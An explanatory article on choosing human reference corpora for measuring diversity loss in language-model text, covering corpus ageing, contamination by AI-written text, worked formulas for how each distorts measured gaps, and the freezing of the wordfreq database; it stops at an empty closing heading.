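# Human reference corpora for measuring AI diversity loss: ageing, AI contamination and the choice between frozen and updated baselines

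## What a human reference corpus does in a measure of diversity

A human reference corpus is a body of text written by people. Researchers compare it with the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether models produce a narrower range of words, subjects, styles or plots than people do. This comparison has become harder since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Text collected before then becomes outdated as people take up new subjects and writing habits, while text collected since may include some that models wrote. Researchers therefore have to choose between an old corpus that is almost certainly human and a current one that may not be, and their choice affects the result.

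*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made one such comparison with three sets of human stories. The study cut each story off at 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of its length and had an open model, OLMo 32B, write the rest. It used a classifier to label the emotion of every sentence, then counted the sentences that carried conflict, surprise or curiosity. In stories from *The New Yorker*, such sentences made up 41.0 per cent of the human endings and 20.7 per cent of the fully trained model's endings, a gap of 20.3 percentage points. The gap was 6.7 points for stories that 28 recruited writers had produced in workshops, and 5.6 points for stories from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. Nearly all of the difference between the three gaps came from the human endings, whose averages spanned 17.8 points, while the model's averages lay within 3.3 points of one another.

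Measured narrowing is the reference's diversity score minus the tested text's score on the same measure, so it depends on the reference as well as the model. This is true of any score, including the share of emotional sentences, which is only a rough stand-in for variety. No single set of stories gives the largest gap on every measure. When Li and colleagues measured how unevenly stories moved from topic to topic, the gap was 0.0247 against StoryStar, 0.0228 against *The New Yorker* and 0.0166 against the workshop stories, with the first two too close to rank.

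The three sets differ in date. The *New Yorker* stories appeared between 1945 and 2019, and Li and colleagues scraped StoryStar in February 2026. The sets also differ in genre and editing, so age alone cannot explain why one gap is almost four times the other.

A single reference corpus can also mix old and new text. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took human stories from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and had ten models write to the same prompts. The human stories date from 2014 to 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. They then tested which of two candidate stories was closer to a third. When the third story and one candidate were human, the human candidate was closer only 30.8 per cent of the time. When the third story and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was closer between 80 and 90 per cent of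 the time for most of the larger models. The human score also depended on which models were in the comparison. With a stricter method of judging, it was 6.8 per cent in a pool with four leading models and 50.0 per cent in a pool with small OLMo models, whose stories resembled human ones less.

### Measures of spread

Most diversity scores measure how spread out a set of texts is without comparing it to any other set. For texts sorted into categories, one such score is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of texts in each category. It is highest when the shares are equal. Four stories with four different endings have an entropy of 2 bits. If three of them share an ending, entropy falls to 0.81 bits, and if all four do, it is zero. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports a lopsided distribution, in which a model tuned for the study compared time to a river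 in 48 per cent of its metaphors for time, although its tuning data had likened time to a sandwich.

Three measures are calculated directly from the words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of sequences. "The old man and the old dog" has six two-word sequences, five of them different, so it scores 0.83. Longer texts score lower because common phrases recur. MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, reduces this dependence on length. It tracks the ratio of different words to all words from the start of a text. Each time the ratio falls to 0.72, that stretch of text ends and the count starts again. The score is the average number of words in a stretch, so a 1,000-word text with ten stretches scores 100, and one with twenty scores 50. The compression ratio is the size of a file divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed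 it by encoding repeated text more briefly. A 100-kilobyte file of stories that shrinks to 40 kilobytes has a ratio of 2.5. If the stories reused each other's sentences, the file might shrink to 25 kilobytes, for a ratio of 4.

Mean pairwise cosine aims at meaning. An encoder, itself a kind of language model, turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and the cosine between two embeddings is near 1 when the encoder treats the texts as alike. For n embeddings x, each scaled to length 1, the measure is

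H = [1 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ xᵢ·xⱼ, over all pairs with i ≠ j.

If two of three stories are identical and the third is unrelated to either, their pairwise cosines are 1, 0 and 0, and H is 0.33. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of different texts, here about 1.9. A higher cosine or compression ratio means less variety, so the subtraction is reversed for these two measures.

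A mean cosine is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the encoder and the length of the texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under one encoder, DeBERTa, and 0.111 under another, mpnet. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and to their first 150, the mean cosine under DeBERTa was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. Fortier and colleagues compared stages of model training with one another and found that answers to most of their 100 open-ended questions had a mean cosine above 0.7 after the first stage of tuning. Judging whether that is narrow by human standards requires a human reference, which shows how people score on the same questions, at similar length and with the same encoder.

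Tail measures track how often uncommon words, topics or forms appear. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four models and found that a group of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara, occurred in 88.3 per cent of the stories. These words are uncommon in published literature. A simple tail measure would calculate the share of a text's vocabulary that is rare in the reference corpus, which requires a large corpus. Clear, in *Trawling the language*, reported from a 1980s dictionary project that over 60 per cent of the different word forms in a 20-million-word sample occurred fewer than four times. A one-million-word corpus would miss many of these forms.

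### Spread within a corpus and distance between corpora

A second family of measures gives the distance between two sets of texts. The best known is MAUVE, which sorts human and model texts into clusters by their embeddings and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. A score near 1 means the two distributions are almost identical. Suppose people write five stories about the sea and five about war, while a model writes five about the sea and five about space. Entropy over subjects is 1 bit for both, so measured narrowing is zero, but MAUVE falls well below 1 because half the stories in each set have no counterpart in the other.

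Li and colleagues measured both properties for style in their *New Yorker* comparison. Before any tuning, the model's style varied six times as much from story to story as that of the human endings. Its distance from the human style was 0.25 by maximum mean discrepancy, where zero means no difference. After full training, the variation had dropped to about half the human level and the distance had grown to 0.52. The untuned model was closer to the human endings in distance, even though its style varied far more than theirs.

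Ageing affects distance measures and spread measures differently. A distance grows when people write about new subjects, even if their writing is as varied as before. CASS's *A new addition to the Brown Family* compares a million-word corpus of British English from 2006 with one of the same size from 2021, both built by Paul Baker. The words most distinctive of the newer corpus were COVID, pandemic and lockdown, and COVID appeared in 114 of its 500 text samples. A model that writes about lockdowns, as people did in 2021, would look more distant from the 2006 corpus than a model that never mentions them. The pandemic would affect a spread measure only to the extent that it crowded out other subjects.

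Some measures of spread contain a hidden reference, which is the average embedding of the whole collection. Researchers often subtract this average from each text's embedding and rescale what remains, to correct for encoders that give every pair of texts a high cosine similarity. Liu and Shu tried this on stories from an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which some writers first saw a story idea from a model. Without the correction, the stories of writers who saw one idea were more alike than those of unaided writers, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. With the correction, they appeared less alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. AI-assisted stories contributed two thirds of the average and lay close to it, so subtracting it left only small differences between them, which the rescaling then enlarged.

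### Three ways a reference changes

Ageing is the growing difference between a fixed corpus and what people write now. It was happening long before chatbots. Liu and Shu found that comments by right-leaning users on the forum r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022. Because DeBERTa gives longer comments higher cosine similarities, a reference corpus drawn from that forum in 2019 would tend to look more uniform than one from 2022, even if the range of opinion had stayed the same.

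Direct contamination is model-written or model-edited text in a corpus that researchers treat as human. The contamination share, c, is the fraction of the corpus made up of such text. If a model wrote or edited 100 of the 1,000 stories in a collection, c is 0.1. If those 100 stories resemble one another, as model stories tend to, they make the reference less varied and so reduce the measured loss of diversity. A simple formula relates the size of this reduction to c.

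Indirect influence is a change in what people themselves write or say because they have read or used model output. For example, Doshi and Hauser's assisted writers wrote their own stories, but the stories were more alike because a model had supplied an idea. A detector of machine text would be right to classify these stories as human. Technical criteria cannot settle whether such writing belongs in a human reference. Leaving it out would misrepresent what people now write, but including it hides part of the effect the researcher set out to measure, because models caused the change. After 2022, indirect influence is also hard to separate from ordinary ageing, since a new habit of phrasing may come from a chatbot or from anywhere else.

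### Four kinds of reference

Researchers have four ways to handle these changes, and each suits a different question.

| Reference | How researchers make it | What they can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fix the corpus at a past date, usually before 30 November 2022 | Is the text narrower than people's writing before chatbots? |
| Updated | Collect the corpus again at each measurement | Is it narrower than what people publish now, with whatever help they had? |
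| Projected | Extend the pre-2022 trend to the present | Is it narrower than human writing would be now if the old trend had continued? |
| Newly collected | Commission or record new text from people under known conditions | Is it narrower than what people write now without a model? |

Frozen and updated references can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose people's writing scored 60 for variety in 2019 and 52 in 2026, and a model scores 50. The model is 10 points below the frozen 2019 reference and 2 points below the updated 2026 one. The 10-point gap is closer to the harm models did if people's writing lost those 8 points through imitating them, but it overstates that harm if the decline had other causes.

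Li and colleagues' story sets resemble three of the four kinds. The *New Yorker* set, which stops at 2019, is frozen. StoryStar in 2026 is the sort of source an updated reference draws on, and machine-written stories can get in because the site reviews nothing before publication. People wrote the workshop stories for the purpose, with drafts, feedback and a final approval. That control takes a lot of work, and the workshop set has only 230 stories, compared with 3,023 from *The New Yorker*.

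A projection needs no new human text, but it depends on the years used to set the trend. Liu and Shu re-examined a finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after December 2022, relative to liberals' comments. The excess was 3.26 standard deviations when the trend line started in January 2019, but only 1.03, which could easily be chance, when it started in January 2021. Conservatives' comments had grown shorter before their length levelled off. The longer trend line projected the early decline into years after it had ended, so a flat series appeared to rise above the line.

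### Sample corpora and monitor corpora

Linguists faced a choice between fixed and moving corpora decades ago. The Brown Corpus, compiled in the 1960s, holds one million words of American English from 1961, in 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. Clear called such collections sample corpora. He saw great merit in their dated, constant text, because researchers can apply different methods to it and compare the results fairly. The moving kind is called a monitor corpus, a 1982 term that Clear credited to the linguist John Sinclair. Under Clear's plan, about a million words of text would pass through a computer each month, and software would record word frequencies and selected quotations. A "sump" of 10 to 20 million words would be kept for re-examination, and the rest would be discarded.

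The argument for updating a corpus was that a fixed one ages. Susan Hunston wrote in 2002 that a corpus without regular updates "rapidly becomes unrepresentative" (quoted in Lancaster University's *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling*). But an updated corpus misleads if the mix of texts in it drifts, so EAGLES's *Monitor corpora*, a European draft standard from the 1990s, recommended adding texts in batches of similar size and composition.

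Davies's *The Corpus of Contemporary American English as the first reliable monitor corpus* shows how a change in a corpus's mix of genres can look like a change in the language. In the American part of the Bank of English, a large corpus that had grown since the 1980s, the share of fiction fell from 29.0 per cent in 1990–94 to 16.2 per cent in 1995–99. Over the same years the past perfect ("had seen") appeared to become about 40 per cent rarer. Within fiction, where the form is most common, it fell by only 6 per cent, so most of the apparent decline came from the smaller share of fiction. Davies's own corpus avoids this problem by adding 20 million words a year in nearly constant proportions of speech, fiction, magazines, newspapers and academic journals.

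The Brown family of corpora takes a middle course between frozen and updated baselines by repeating the same sampling plan at intervals. *A year to remember?* (Baker, 2023) compares its British members, which cover 1931, 1961, 1991, 2006 and 2021. The available sources can change even when the plan stays the same. Collecting the 2021 corpus took Baker about three times as long as the 2006 one, because many magazines had closed off free access and fewer novelists posted sample chapters. He took fiction from Kindle previews instead and relaxed the rule that every text must also exist on paper. He finished in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and expects to build the next edition in 2036.

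By then the compilers will be adding new text without knowing whether people wrote it, a problem the monitor corpus was never meant to solve. Clear saw no reason to keep old text once the software had processed it, because more was easy to find. An entomologist who wants more beetles, he wrote, will find "plenty of them in the wild". Text is still plentiful, but it can no longer be assumed to be human. Some keepers of older collections therefore compare them to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of contamination from fallout.

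## How an old or contaminated reference changes the measured gap

A researcher who wants to know how far a model falls short of people writing now needs the current human score, which a frozen reference cannot give. Adding and subtracting that score splits the measured gap into two parts:

measured gap = (people now − model) + (people then − people now)

Higher scores mean more varied text. The first bracket is the gap with today's writers. The second is the error that ageing introduces.

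If human writing has become less varied since the reference date, the second bracket is positive and a frozen reference overstates narrowing relative to people now, as in the earlier example, where people's score fell from 60 to 52 and the model scored 50. If human writing has become more varied, the frozen reference understates narrowing. If people's score had risen from 60 to 66, the frozen reference would still give a gap of 10 points, but the gap with current writers would be 16. The same rise could even reverse the result, because a model scoring 63 would appear 3 points more varied than people by the old reference but would be 3 points less varied than current writers.

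The error is the same size for every model compared with the same frozen corpus. It cancels when researchers subtract one model's gap from another's, so a frozen reference can rank models correctly even when it misstates how far each one is from people today.

The size of the error depends on the kind of writing. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) compared prize-winning and shortlisted novels from before and after 2011, and the mean pairwise cosines of the two groups differed by only 0.001. Chapters that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote from a one-line prompt had a mean cosine 0.047 higher than the novels, so replacing the older novels with the newer ones would change the gap by about 2 per cent. Online forums can change faster. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the mean cosine of right-leaning users' comments on r/AskConservatives fell by 0.0056 after Liu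 and Shu controlled for length, so a reference from the earlier years would show less narrowing than one from the later years. Most of the fall occurred because a few prolific authors and busy threads dominated the forum less, not because people wrote differently. Less than a third came from unrelated comments becoming less alike.

### Contamination when each text has its own score

The effect of AI text in an updated reference is easiest to calculate for a measure that gives each text its own score and then averages the scores, as a researcher might do with MTLD. A reference with contamination share c then has the score

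reference = (1 − c) · people + c · AI text

If the AI text in the reference scores the same as the model under test, subtracting the model's score leaves

measured gap = (1 − c) · (people − model)

Suppose clean human text scores 100 and the model scores 80, a gap of 20 per cent. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. With c at 0.24, the reference scores 95.2 and the gap is 15.2 per cent of the clean human score. A researcher who repeated the measurement as c rose from 0 to 0.24 would see the gap shrink by about a quarter. The model would appear to have recovered some variety, even though neither the model nor the people had changed.

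The AI text in a corpus need not resemble the model under test, and the general formula allows for that:

measured gap = (people − model) − c · (people − AI text)

Pages that people wrote and a model edited may score between human text and the model's own output. If all the AI text in the example scored 90, the measured gap would be 17.6 points. Text from older chatbots may be less varied than a new model's output. If the AI text scored 70, the gap would be 12.8 points, and once the AI share c passed two thirds, the new model would appear more varied than the supposedly human reference. If the AI text scores the same as the model under test, the gap can shrink towards zero but cannot change sign.

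A researcher who knows c can correct the simple version of the error by dividing the measured gap by 1 − c. Dividing 15.2 by 0.76 gives the original 20. The correction requires an accurate estimate of c for the researcher's own corpus. If the researcher estimated c at 0.15 when it was 0.24, the corrected gap would be 17.9.

### Contamination when the measure compares pairs

Mean pairwise cosine does not follow this formula, because it scores pairs of texts. If someone draws two texts at random from a large mixed corpus, the chance that people wrote both is (1 − c)², the chance that a model wrote both is c², and the chance of one of each is 2c(1 − c). The mean cosine of the mixture is therefore

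S = (1 − c)² · S_hh + 2c(1 − c) · S_hm + c² · S_mm

where S_hh is the average similarity between two human texts, S_mm between two AI texts, and S_hm between a human text and an AI text. A higher S means less variety.

Websites provide realistic values for two of these terms. In a sample from the Internet Archive, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found a mean cosine of 0.0526 among non-AI sites and 0.0701 among AI-generated or AI-assisted ones, so the true gap is 0.0175. The AI-generated or AI-assisted sites made up roughly 35 per cent of new sites by mid-2025. The measured gap depends on S_hm, for which the table below uses assumed values.

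| Assumed S_hm | Mean cosine of the mixed reference | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0607 | 0.0584 | 0.0117 |
| 0.0526 | 0.0547 | 0.0154 |
| 0.0479 | 0.0526 | 0.0175 |
| 0.0400 | 0.0490 | 0.0211 |

When S_hm is above about 0.048, the mixed reference looks less diverse than clean human text, so the measured gap is too small. Below that value, the mixed reference looks more diverse and the gap is too large, even though the AI sites are more alike than the human ones.

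The first row shows the highest possible S_hm, about 0.061. Liu and Shu observe that the mean cosine of a large collection is almost exactly the squared length of its average embedding, so the average embeddings of the human and AI sites have lengths of about √0.0526, or 0.229, and √0.0701, or 0.265. S_hm is the product of these lengths and the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Since no cosine exceeds 1, S_hm cannot exceed 0.229 × 0.265.

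The same geometry explains how narrow text can make a corpus look more varied. Liu and Shu calculate the squared distance between the average embeddings of two groups, which for human and AI text is d² = S_hh + S_mm − 2·S_hm. Substituting this into the mixture formula gives

S = (1 − c) · S_hh + c · S_mm − c(1 − c) · d²

The first two terms are a plain average of the two groups' similarities, as in the text-by-text case. The last term lowers the similarity when the groups lie far apart. AI text reduces the variety of a corpus by being repetitive and increases it by being unlike the human text, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

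Ecologists have long distinguished diversity within groups from diversity between them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with two forests that contain the same 50 tree species. In one forest, every small plot contains all 50, while in the other, each plot contains a single species, which varies from plot to plot. Measuring diversity across the whole forest gives both the same score.

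Text pooled from several language models can be more varied than text from one. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects, 50 times each, and measured variety as one minus the mean cosine similarity between texts, including each text's similarity to itself. Variety averaged 0.191 within a single model and 0.341 across all the models together, so differences between models accounted for about 44 per cent of the pooled variety. The AI text in a web corpus comes from many models, so it may be considerably more varied than the output of the single model a researcher is testing. The researcher should therefore not assume in the calculation that the two have the same variety score.

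In Wilkens's comparison of novels, S_hm was well below the tipping point. The prize-winning and shortlisted novels had a mean cosine of 0.635 with one another, and GPT-5's chapters from the one-line prompt had 0.682. The average between a novel and a chapter, S_hm, was 0.525. If these chapters made up a quarter of the reference, its mean cosine would drop to 0.597 and the measured gap would grow from 0.047 to 0.085. The reference would look more varied than the novels alone until AI chapters made up 82 per cent of it. For mystery novels, where the true gap was 0.010, the same contamination would produce a measured gap of 0.070.

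Some of this distance may come from comparing single AI chapters with averages over whole books, as Wilkens did. The result also depends on the prompt. When Wilkens gave GPT-5 detailed instructions and an invented author's biography, its chapters were more varied than the novels, with a mean cosine of 0.580 to each other and 0.541 to the novels. If these chapters made up a quarter of the reference, the difference in mean cosine between the reference and the model's chapters would shrink from 0.055 to 0.016.

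Contamination affects measures of distance between a model and a reference more predictably. If the AI text has the same average embedding as the model under test, adding it moves the reference's average straight towards the model's. When AI text makes up a share c of the reference, the distance shrinks to 1 − c of its true size, and the squared distance to (1 − c)². At a share of 0.24, the squared distance would be 42 per cent too small. A contaminated reference can make a model look closer to people than it is and, on a measure of spread, narrower than it is.

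### Contamination in counts of topics and rare words

Entropy over topics can also move in either direction. If people spread their texts evenly over eight topics, the entropy is 3 bits. If a model writes equally about two, its entropy is 1 bit, so the true gap is 2 bits. When AI text with the model's habits makes up a quarter of the reference, the measured gap falls to about 1.9 bits if the model's two topics are among the eight, and rises to about 2.3 bits if neither is.

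If the model's two topics are among the eight, each of them accounts for 21.9 per cent of the mixture and each of the other six for 9.4 per cent. The mixture's entropy is then 2.88 bits, and the measured gap falls to 1.88 bits. If both of the model's topics are new, the mixture covers ten topics, its entropy is 3.31 bits, and the gap rises to 2.31 bits. If only one is new, the entropy is 3.10 bits and the gap still rises, to 2.10 bits.

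The figure of 3.31 bits follows from a rule that *The Divergence Index* (2015) credits to Theil: total entropy is the entropy between groups plus the average entropy within them. People and models form two groups with no topics in common. The 75-to-25 split between them has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the average entropy within them is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1, or 2.5 bits. When the groups share topics, the split adds less than 0.81 bits to the total.

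*Multiplicative Decomposition of Heterogeneity in Mixtures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) explains that diversity within groups is a lower bound on the diversity of the pool. The reference in this example must therefore have at least 2.5 bits, and the measured gap must be at least 1.5 bits, which is 1 − c times the true gap. When the contaminant behaves like the model under test, the entropy gap therefore shrinks by at most the amount given by the simple formula for averages.

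The direction of the error can change as contamination increases. With two new topics, the entropy of the reference peaks at 3.32 bits when contamination reaches 20 per cent, because all ten topics are then equally common. It returns to 3 bits at 50 per cent and then keeps falling. Researchers who updated such a reference every year would see the model's gap widen and then close, even if the model had not changed.

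Contamination usually makes the loss of rare words and forms look smaller than it is. Suppose people use a form 10 times per million words, and the AI text in the reference never contains it. If AI text makes up 24 per cent of the words in the reference, the form's frequency there drops to 7.6 per million. A tested model that uses the form 5 times per million would then seem 34 per cent short of the human rate, when it is 50 per cent short.

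The assumption that models neglect rare forms has some support. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a system for detecting AI text in training data, reports that capable models keep a broad vocabulary but use fewer rare words. A general measure of vocabulary such as MTLD may therefore change little even when a corpus has lost many rare words. The system scores a corpus by its distance from uncontaminated text, so it too depends on a clean reference.

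Forms that models overuse produce the same kind of error. If people used a name 10 times per million words and AI text used it 200 times, its frequency in the contaminated reference would be 55.6 per million. A model that used the name 200 times per million would appear to overuse it by a factor of 3.6, when the true factor is 20. A researcher who defined rare words as those below 50 per million would also exclude the name, and so miss one of the clearest signs of repetition.

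Word frequencies depend on the AI share of words, which differs from the AI share of texts if AI texts are longer or shorter than the others. If 24 per cent of the pages were AI text and those pages were twice as long as the others, they would supply 39 per cent of the words, and the form's frequency would fall to 6.1 per million. In a small corpus, the frequency can also drop by chance. A one-million-word sample of clean text would contain the form about 10 times, give or take 3, so a drop to 7.6 could easily be chance. In 20 million words, the expected counts would be 200 for clean text and 152 for contaminated text, and the difference would be clear.

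### A test with Danish news

Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, tested what happens when AI articles replace human ones. They sorted 104,761 articles published on Danish news sites in 2022 into 9,267 news events. They then replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the articles on each event with versions by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Llama 4 Scout. Each version drew on one or two other articles about the same event and imitated the style of the outlet whose article it replaced. They measured the mean cosine similarity between articles on the same event.

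Many articles in the full collection were based on copy from Ritzau, the national news agency, and human articles on the same event had a mean cosine similarity of 0.79. Replacing some human articles with AI articles lowered the similarity in every condition, so the contaminated collection was more varied than the clean one. Removing the agency-based articles lowered the human mean to 0.70. In this more varied human collection, AI versions of single articles tended to raise the similarity, while AI versions that combined two articles lowered it.

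On average, the AI articles were less similar to other articles on the same event than human articles were, by 0.049 for GPT-4o and 0.097 for DeepSeek. But each AI article's similarity scores also varied less, with a standard deviation that was lower by 0.020 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. A model can therefore write in a narrow way and still add variety to a corpus, if its text differs enough from the human text around it.

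Those differences in average similarity come from collections in which 10 per cent of the articles were AI versions. For GPT-4o, the difference disappeared when AI versions made up 50 per cent of the collection. This is consistent with the formula for pairs, because each AI article is compared with more AI articles when the collection contains more of them.

The experiment probably favoured variety, because Johansen and Baumann's prompts asked the models to differ from their sources in style and tone. The added variety was mainly in wording. The AI articles left out names and numbers from their sources much more often than they added new ones, so a higher diversity score went with less information. Newsrooms that use models in other ways could produce a different result. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each corpus, which for mean cosine requires estimating S_hh,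 S_mm and S_hm from a sample of texts of known origin.

### Comparing the two errors

When a frozen and an updated reference give different gaps, the difference alone is not enough to tell whether the frozen one is out of date or the updated one is contaminated. Suppose a model's gap is 20 points by the frozen reference and 15.2 by the updated one. Human writing may have lost 4.8 points of variety since the frozen corpus was collected, with no AI text in the updated corpus. Alternatively, human writing may not have changed, and 24 per cent of the updated corpus may be AI text that resembles the model's. The model's gap with people now is 15.2 points in the first case and 20 in the second. Telling these cases apart requires an independent estimate of the share of AI text in the updated corpus.

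| Reference and measure | Source of the error | Measured narrowing relative to people now |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, any diversity score | Human writing has changed since the reference date | Too large if human variety has fallen, too small if it has risen |
| Updated, average of text scores | AI text shifts the average | Too small if AI text scores below human text, too large if it scores above |
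| Updated, mean cosine or entropy | AI text is repetitive but may also be unlike human text | Too small if it covers the same ground as people, too large if it adds enough that is new |
| Updated, frequency of rare forms | AI text dilutes the forms that models avoid | Too small |

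## Word frequencies frozen at 2021 and the archives of pre-chatbot text

Robyn Speer, the developer of the free word-frequency database wordfreq, had to choose between letting it age and updating it with sources contaminated by AI-generated text. She had added newly collected text for years, but in September 2024 it became widely known that she had stopped. Wordfreq therefore records usage only up to about 2021.

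### What wordfreq measured

wordfreq gives the frequency of a word in any of more than 40 languages. In English, for example, "cafe" appears 12.3 times per million words and "café" 5.6 times. For the languages with the most data, the lists include words that appear as rarely as once per 100 million words. A researcher could use such a list to decide which words count as rare in a tail measure. By default wordfreq returns zero for anything rarer, so it cannot separate a very rare word from a misspelling.

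Speer's documentation for *wordfreq* lists eight kinds of source: Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter, Reddit and a miscellaneous category that holds one Chinese word list. The English data comes from the first seven. ConceptNet's blog post *wordfreq 1.5* explains that frequency lists based only on Wikipedia are easier to make but misrepresent how common words are outside an encyclopedia.

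To combine the sources, Speer found each word's frequency in every source, dropped the highest and lowest values, and averaged the rest. She then rescaled the averages so that they added up to 1.

Trimming works well when only one source is unusual. Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in all seven English sources, and its frequency on web pages then jumps to 100. The rule drops the web figure, and the average stays at 10. If the frequency jumps to 100 on the web, Twitter and Reddit, the rule drops only one of the three high figures, along with one low figure. Two figures of 100 and three of 10 remain, and their average is 46. If all seven sources shift, trimming has no effect. Chatbots can cause such shared shifts, because people use the same few models to write web pages, news articles and Reddit comments.

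The sources also differ in age. The book data come from a 2012 release, part of the news data from 2014 and most of the subtitles from 2018. A word coined in 2020 could not appear in the books or the subtitles. If its frequency were 10 per million in the other five sources and zero in these two, trimming would leave four tens and a zero, which average 8 per million. wordfreq therefore already lagged behind current usage when Speer froze it.

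Although wordfreq's data is frozen at 2021, it projects how often people write later years such as "2026". It stores a single frequency for all four-digit numbers and divides it among them with a formula. The formula treats every year from 2019 to 2039 as the present, so the frequency for "2026" is a guess that people still write the current year about as often as they used to.

### Why Speer stopped

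Speer gave three reasons in a note called *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. One was that generative AI had polluted the data. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage ..." she wrote. The web text in wordfreq came from OSCAR, a large multilingual collection of web pages, and Speer wrote that the web was now full of model output that skewed word frequencies. Her example was "delve", a word ChatGPT often used, which she said had become about ten times as frequent overall.

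Speer's note does not estimate the share of contaminated text, and that share cannot be inferred from one word. The web was only one of seven English sources, so trimming would have removed its frequency for any word where it alone was an outlier. Contamination would have seriously distorted the frequencies only if it had also reached other sources, or if the number of sources had fallen.

Speer's next reason was that data that used to be free had become expensive or unavailable. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers had used Twitter's data interfaces since 2006, until the company restricted access in 2023. The old free plan for academics had allowed 100 million tweets a month. According to Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, a new plan at $100 a month allowed 10,000, and the plans suited to serious research started at $42,000 a month. Reddit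 stopped publishing archives of its comments and began selling them, at a price that Speer thought only OpenAI would pay.

Without new data from Twitter and Reddit, an updated English list would have had five sources instead of seven, and only three after trimming the highest and lowest values for each word. Suppose a word appeared 10 times per million in every source until AI text raised it to 100 on the web and Wikipedia. The trimmed average would be 28 per million with seven sources and 40 with five. Other languages had fewer sources. Indonesian had only Wikipedia, subtitles and Twitter, so without new Twitter data it would have fallen below wordfreq's minimum of three.

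Speer's remaining reason was an objection to the AI industry. She wrote that collecting large amounts of text had once seemed harmless, but that people now suspected anyone who did it of training a model. She did not want to work on anything that might benefit generative AI. *Wordfreq Shuts Down*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Hat, quotes her as writing that "OpenAI and Google can collect their own damn data."

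News reports put the pollution first, as in the headline of Slashdot's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* (2024). But the lost sources and Speer's objection to the industry could have ended the project even if the web had stayed clean, so the closure is weak evidence of how contaminated the web was in 2024. The data stop at 2021 because Speer last collected them then, before ChatGPT existed, so the freeze date is not evidence of when contamination began.

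### The comparison with steel

wordfreq is one of many collections that people now value because they predate chatbots. The usual comparison is with low-background steel, which manufacturers made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmaking involves blowing air or oxygen into molten iron. Nuclear tests released radioactive particles into the atmosphere, and traces of them, such as cobalt-60, ended up in new steel. Those traces can disturb a Geiger counter or a particle detector, so builders of sensitive instruments salvaged older steel, often from sunken ships.

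People were applying the comparison to online text by December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's release. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, applied it to training data and predicted that text unmodified by AI would become harder to find. Rickard noted that even workers paid to label data by hand were already using language models to do it.

John Graham-Cumming, chief technology officer of Cloudflare until 2025, created lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a catalogue that points to collections from before the spread of AI-generated content. One example is a downloadable copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. He said on Hacker News that he wanted to keep track of material known to be human-made.

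The comparison has limits. Atmospheric radiation from human sources peaked at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about 4 per cent above the natural level, and began to fall in 1963, when a treaty banned most nuclear tests above ground. By 2008 it was down to 0.005 millisieverts, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. The AI share of the web has risen instead, and Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 24 per cent for August 2026. Cobalt-60 also loses half its radioactivity about every five years, while a machine-written page remains machine-written for as long as it exists.

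Unlike old steel, an old record of language goes out of date, and this difference matters more for measuring narrowing. The name "ChatGPT" did not exist in 2021, so wordfreq has no entry for it. A tail measure based on wordfreq would count it as a rare word, although people now use it every day.

Such errors can hide narrowing. Suppose 2.0 per cent of the words in human text from 2021 are rare by wordfreq's list, compared with 1.5 per cent in a model's text from 2026, so the measured narrowing is 0.5 percentage points. If everyday words too new for the list make up 0.3 points of the model's score, its real use of rare words is 1.2 per cent, and the actual narrowing is 0.8 points.

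A physicist can also test a steel plate for radioactivity, but there is no equally reliable test for text. Rickard described model output as "relatively undetectable". A researcher who wants human text therefore relies on its date, which shows only that the text predates chatbots such as ChatGPT.

How pure a text corpus must be depends on its use, as with steel. Even pre-war steel is too radioactive to shield some physics experiments, so their builders use copper, or lead from Roman shipwrecks. In a text corpus, 1 per cent contamination hardly affects an average. In the earlier example, where people scored 100 for variety and AI text 80, the mixture would score 99.8. But if AI text uses a name 20 times as often as people do, the same 1 per cent raises the name's measured frequency by 19 per cent.

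### Machine text before ChatGPT

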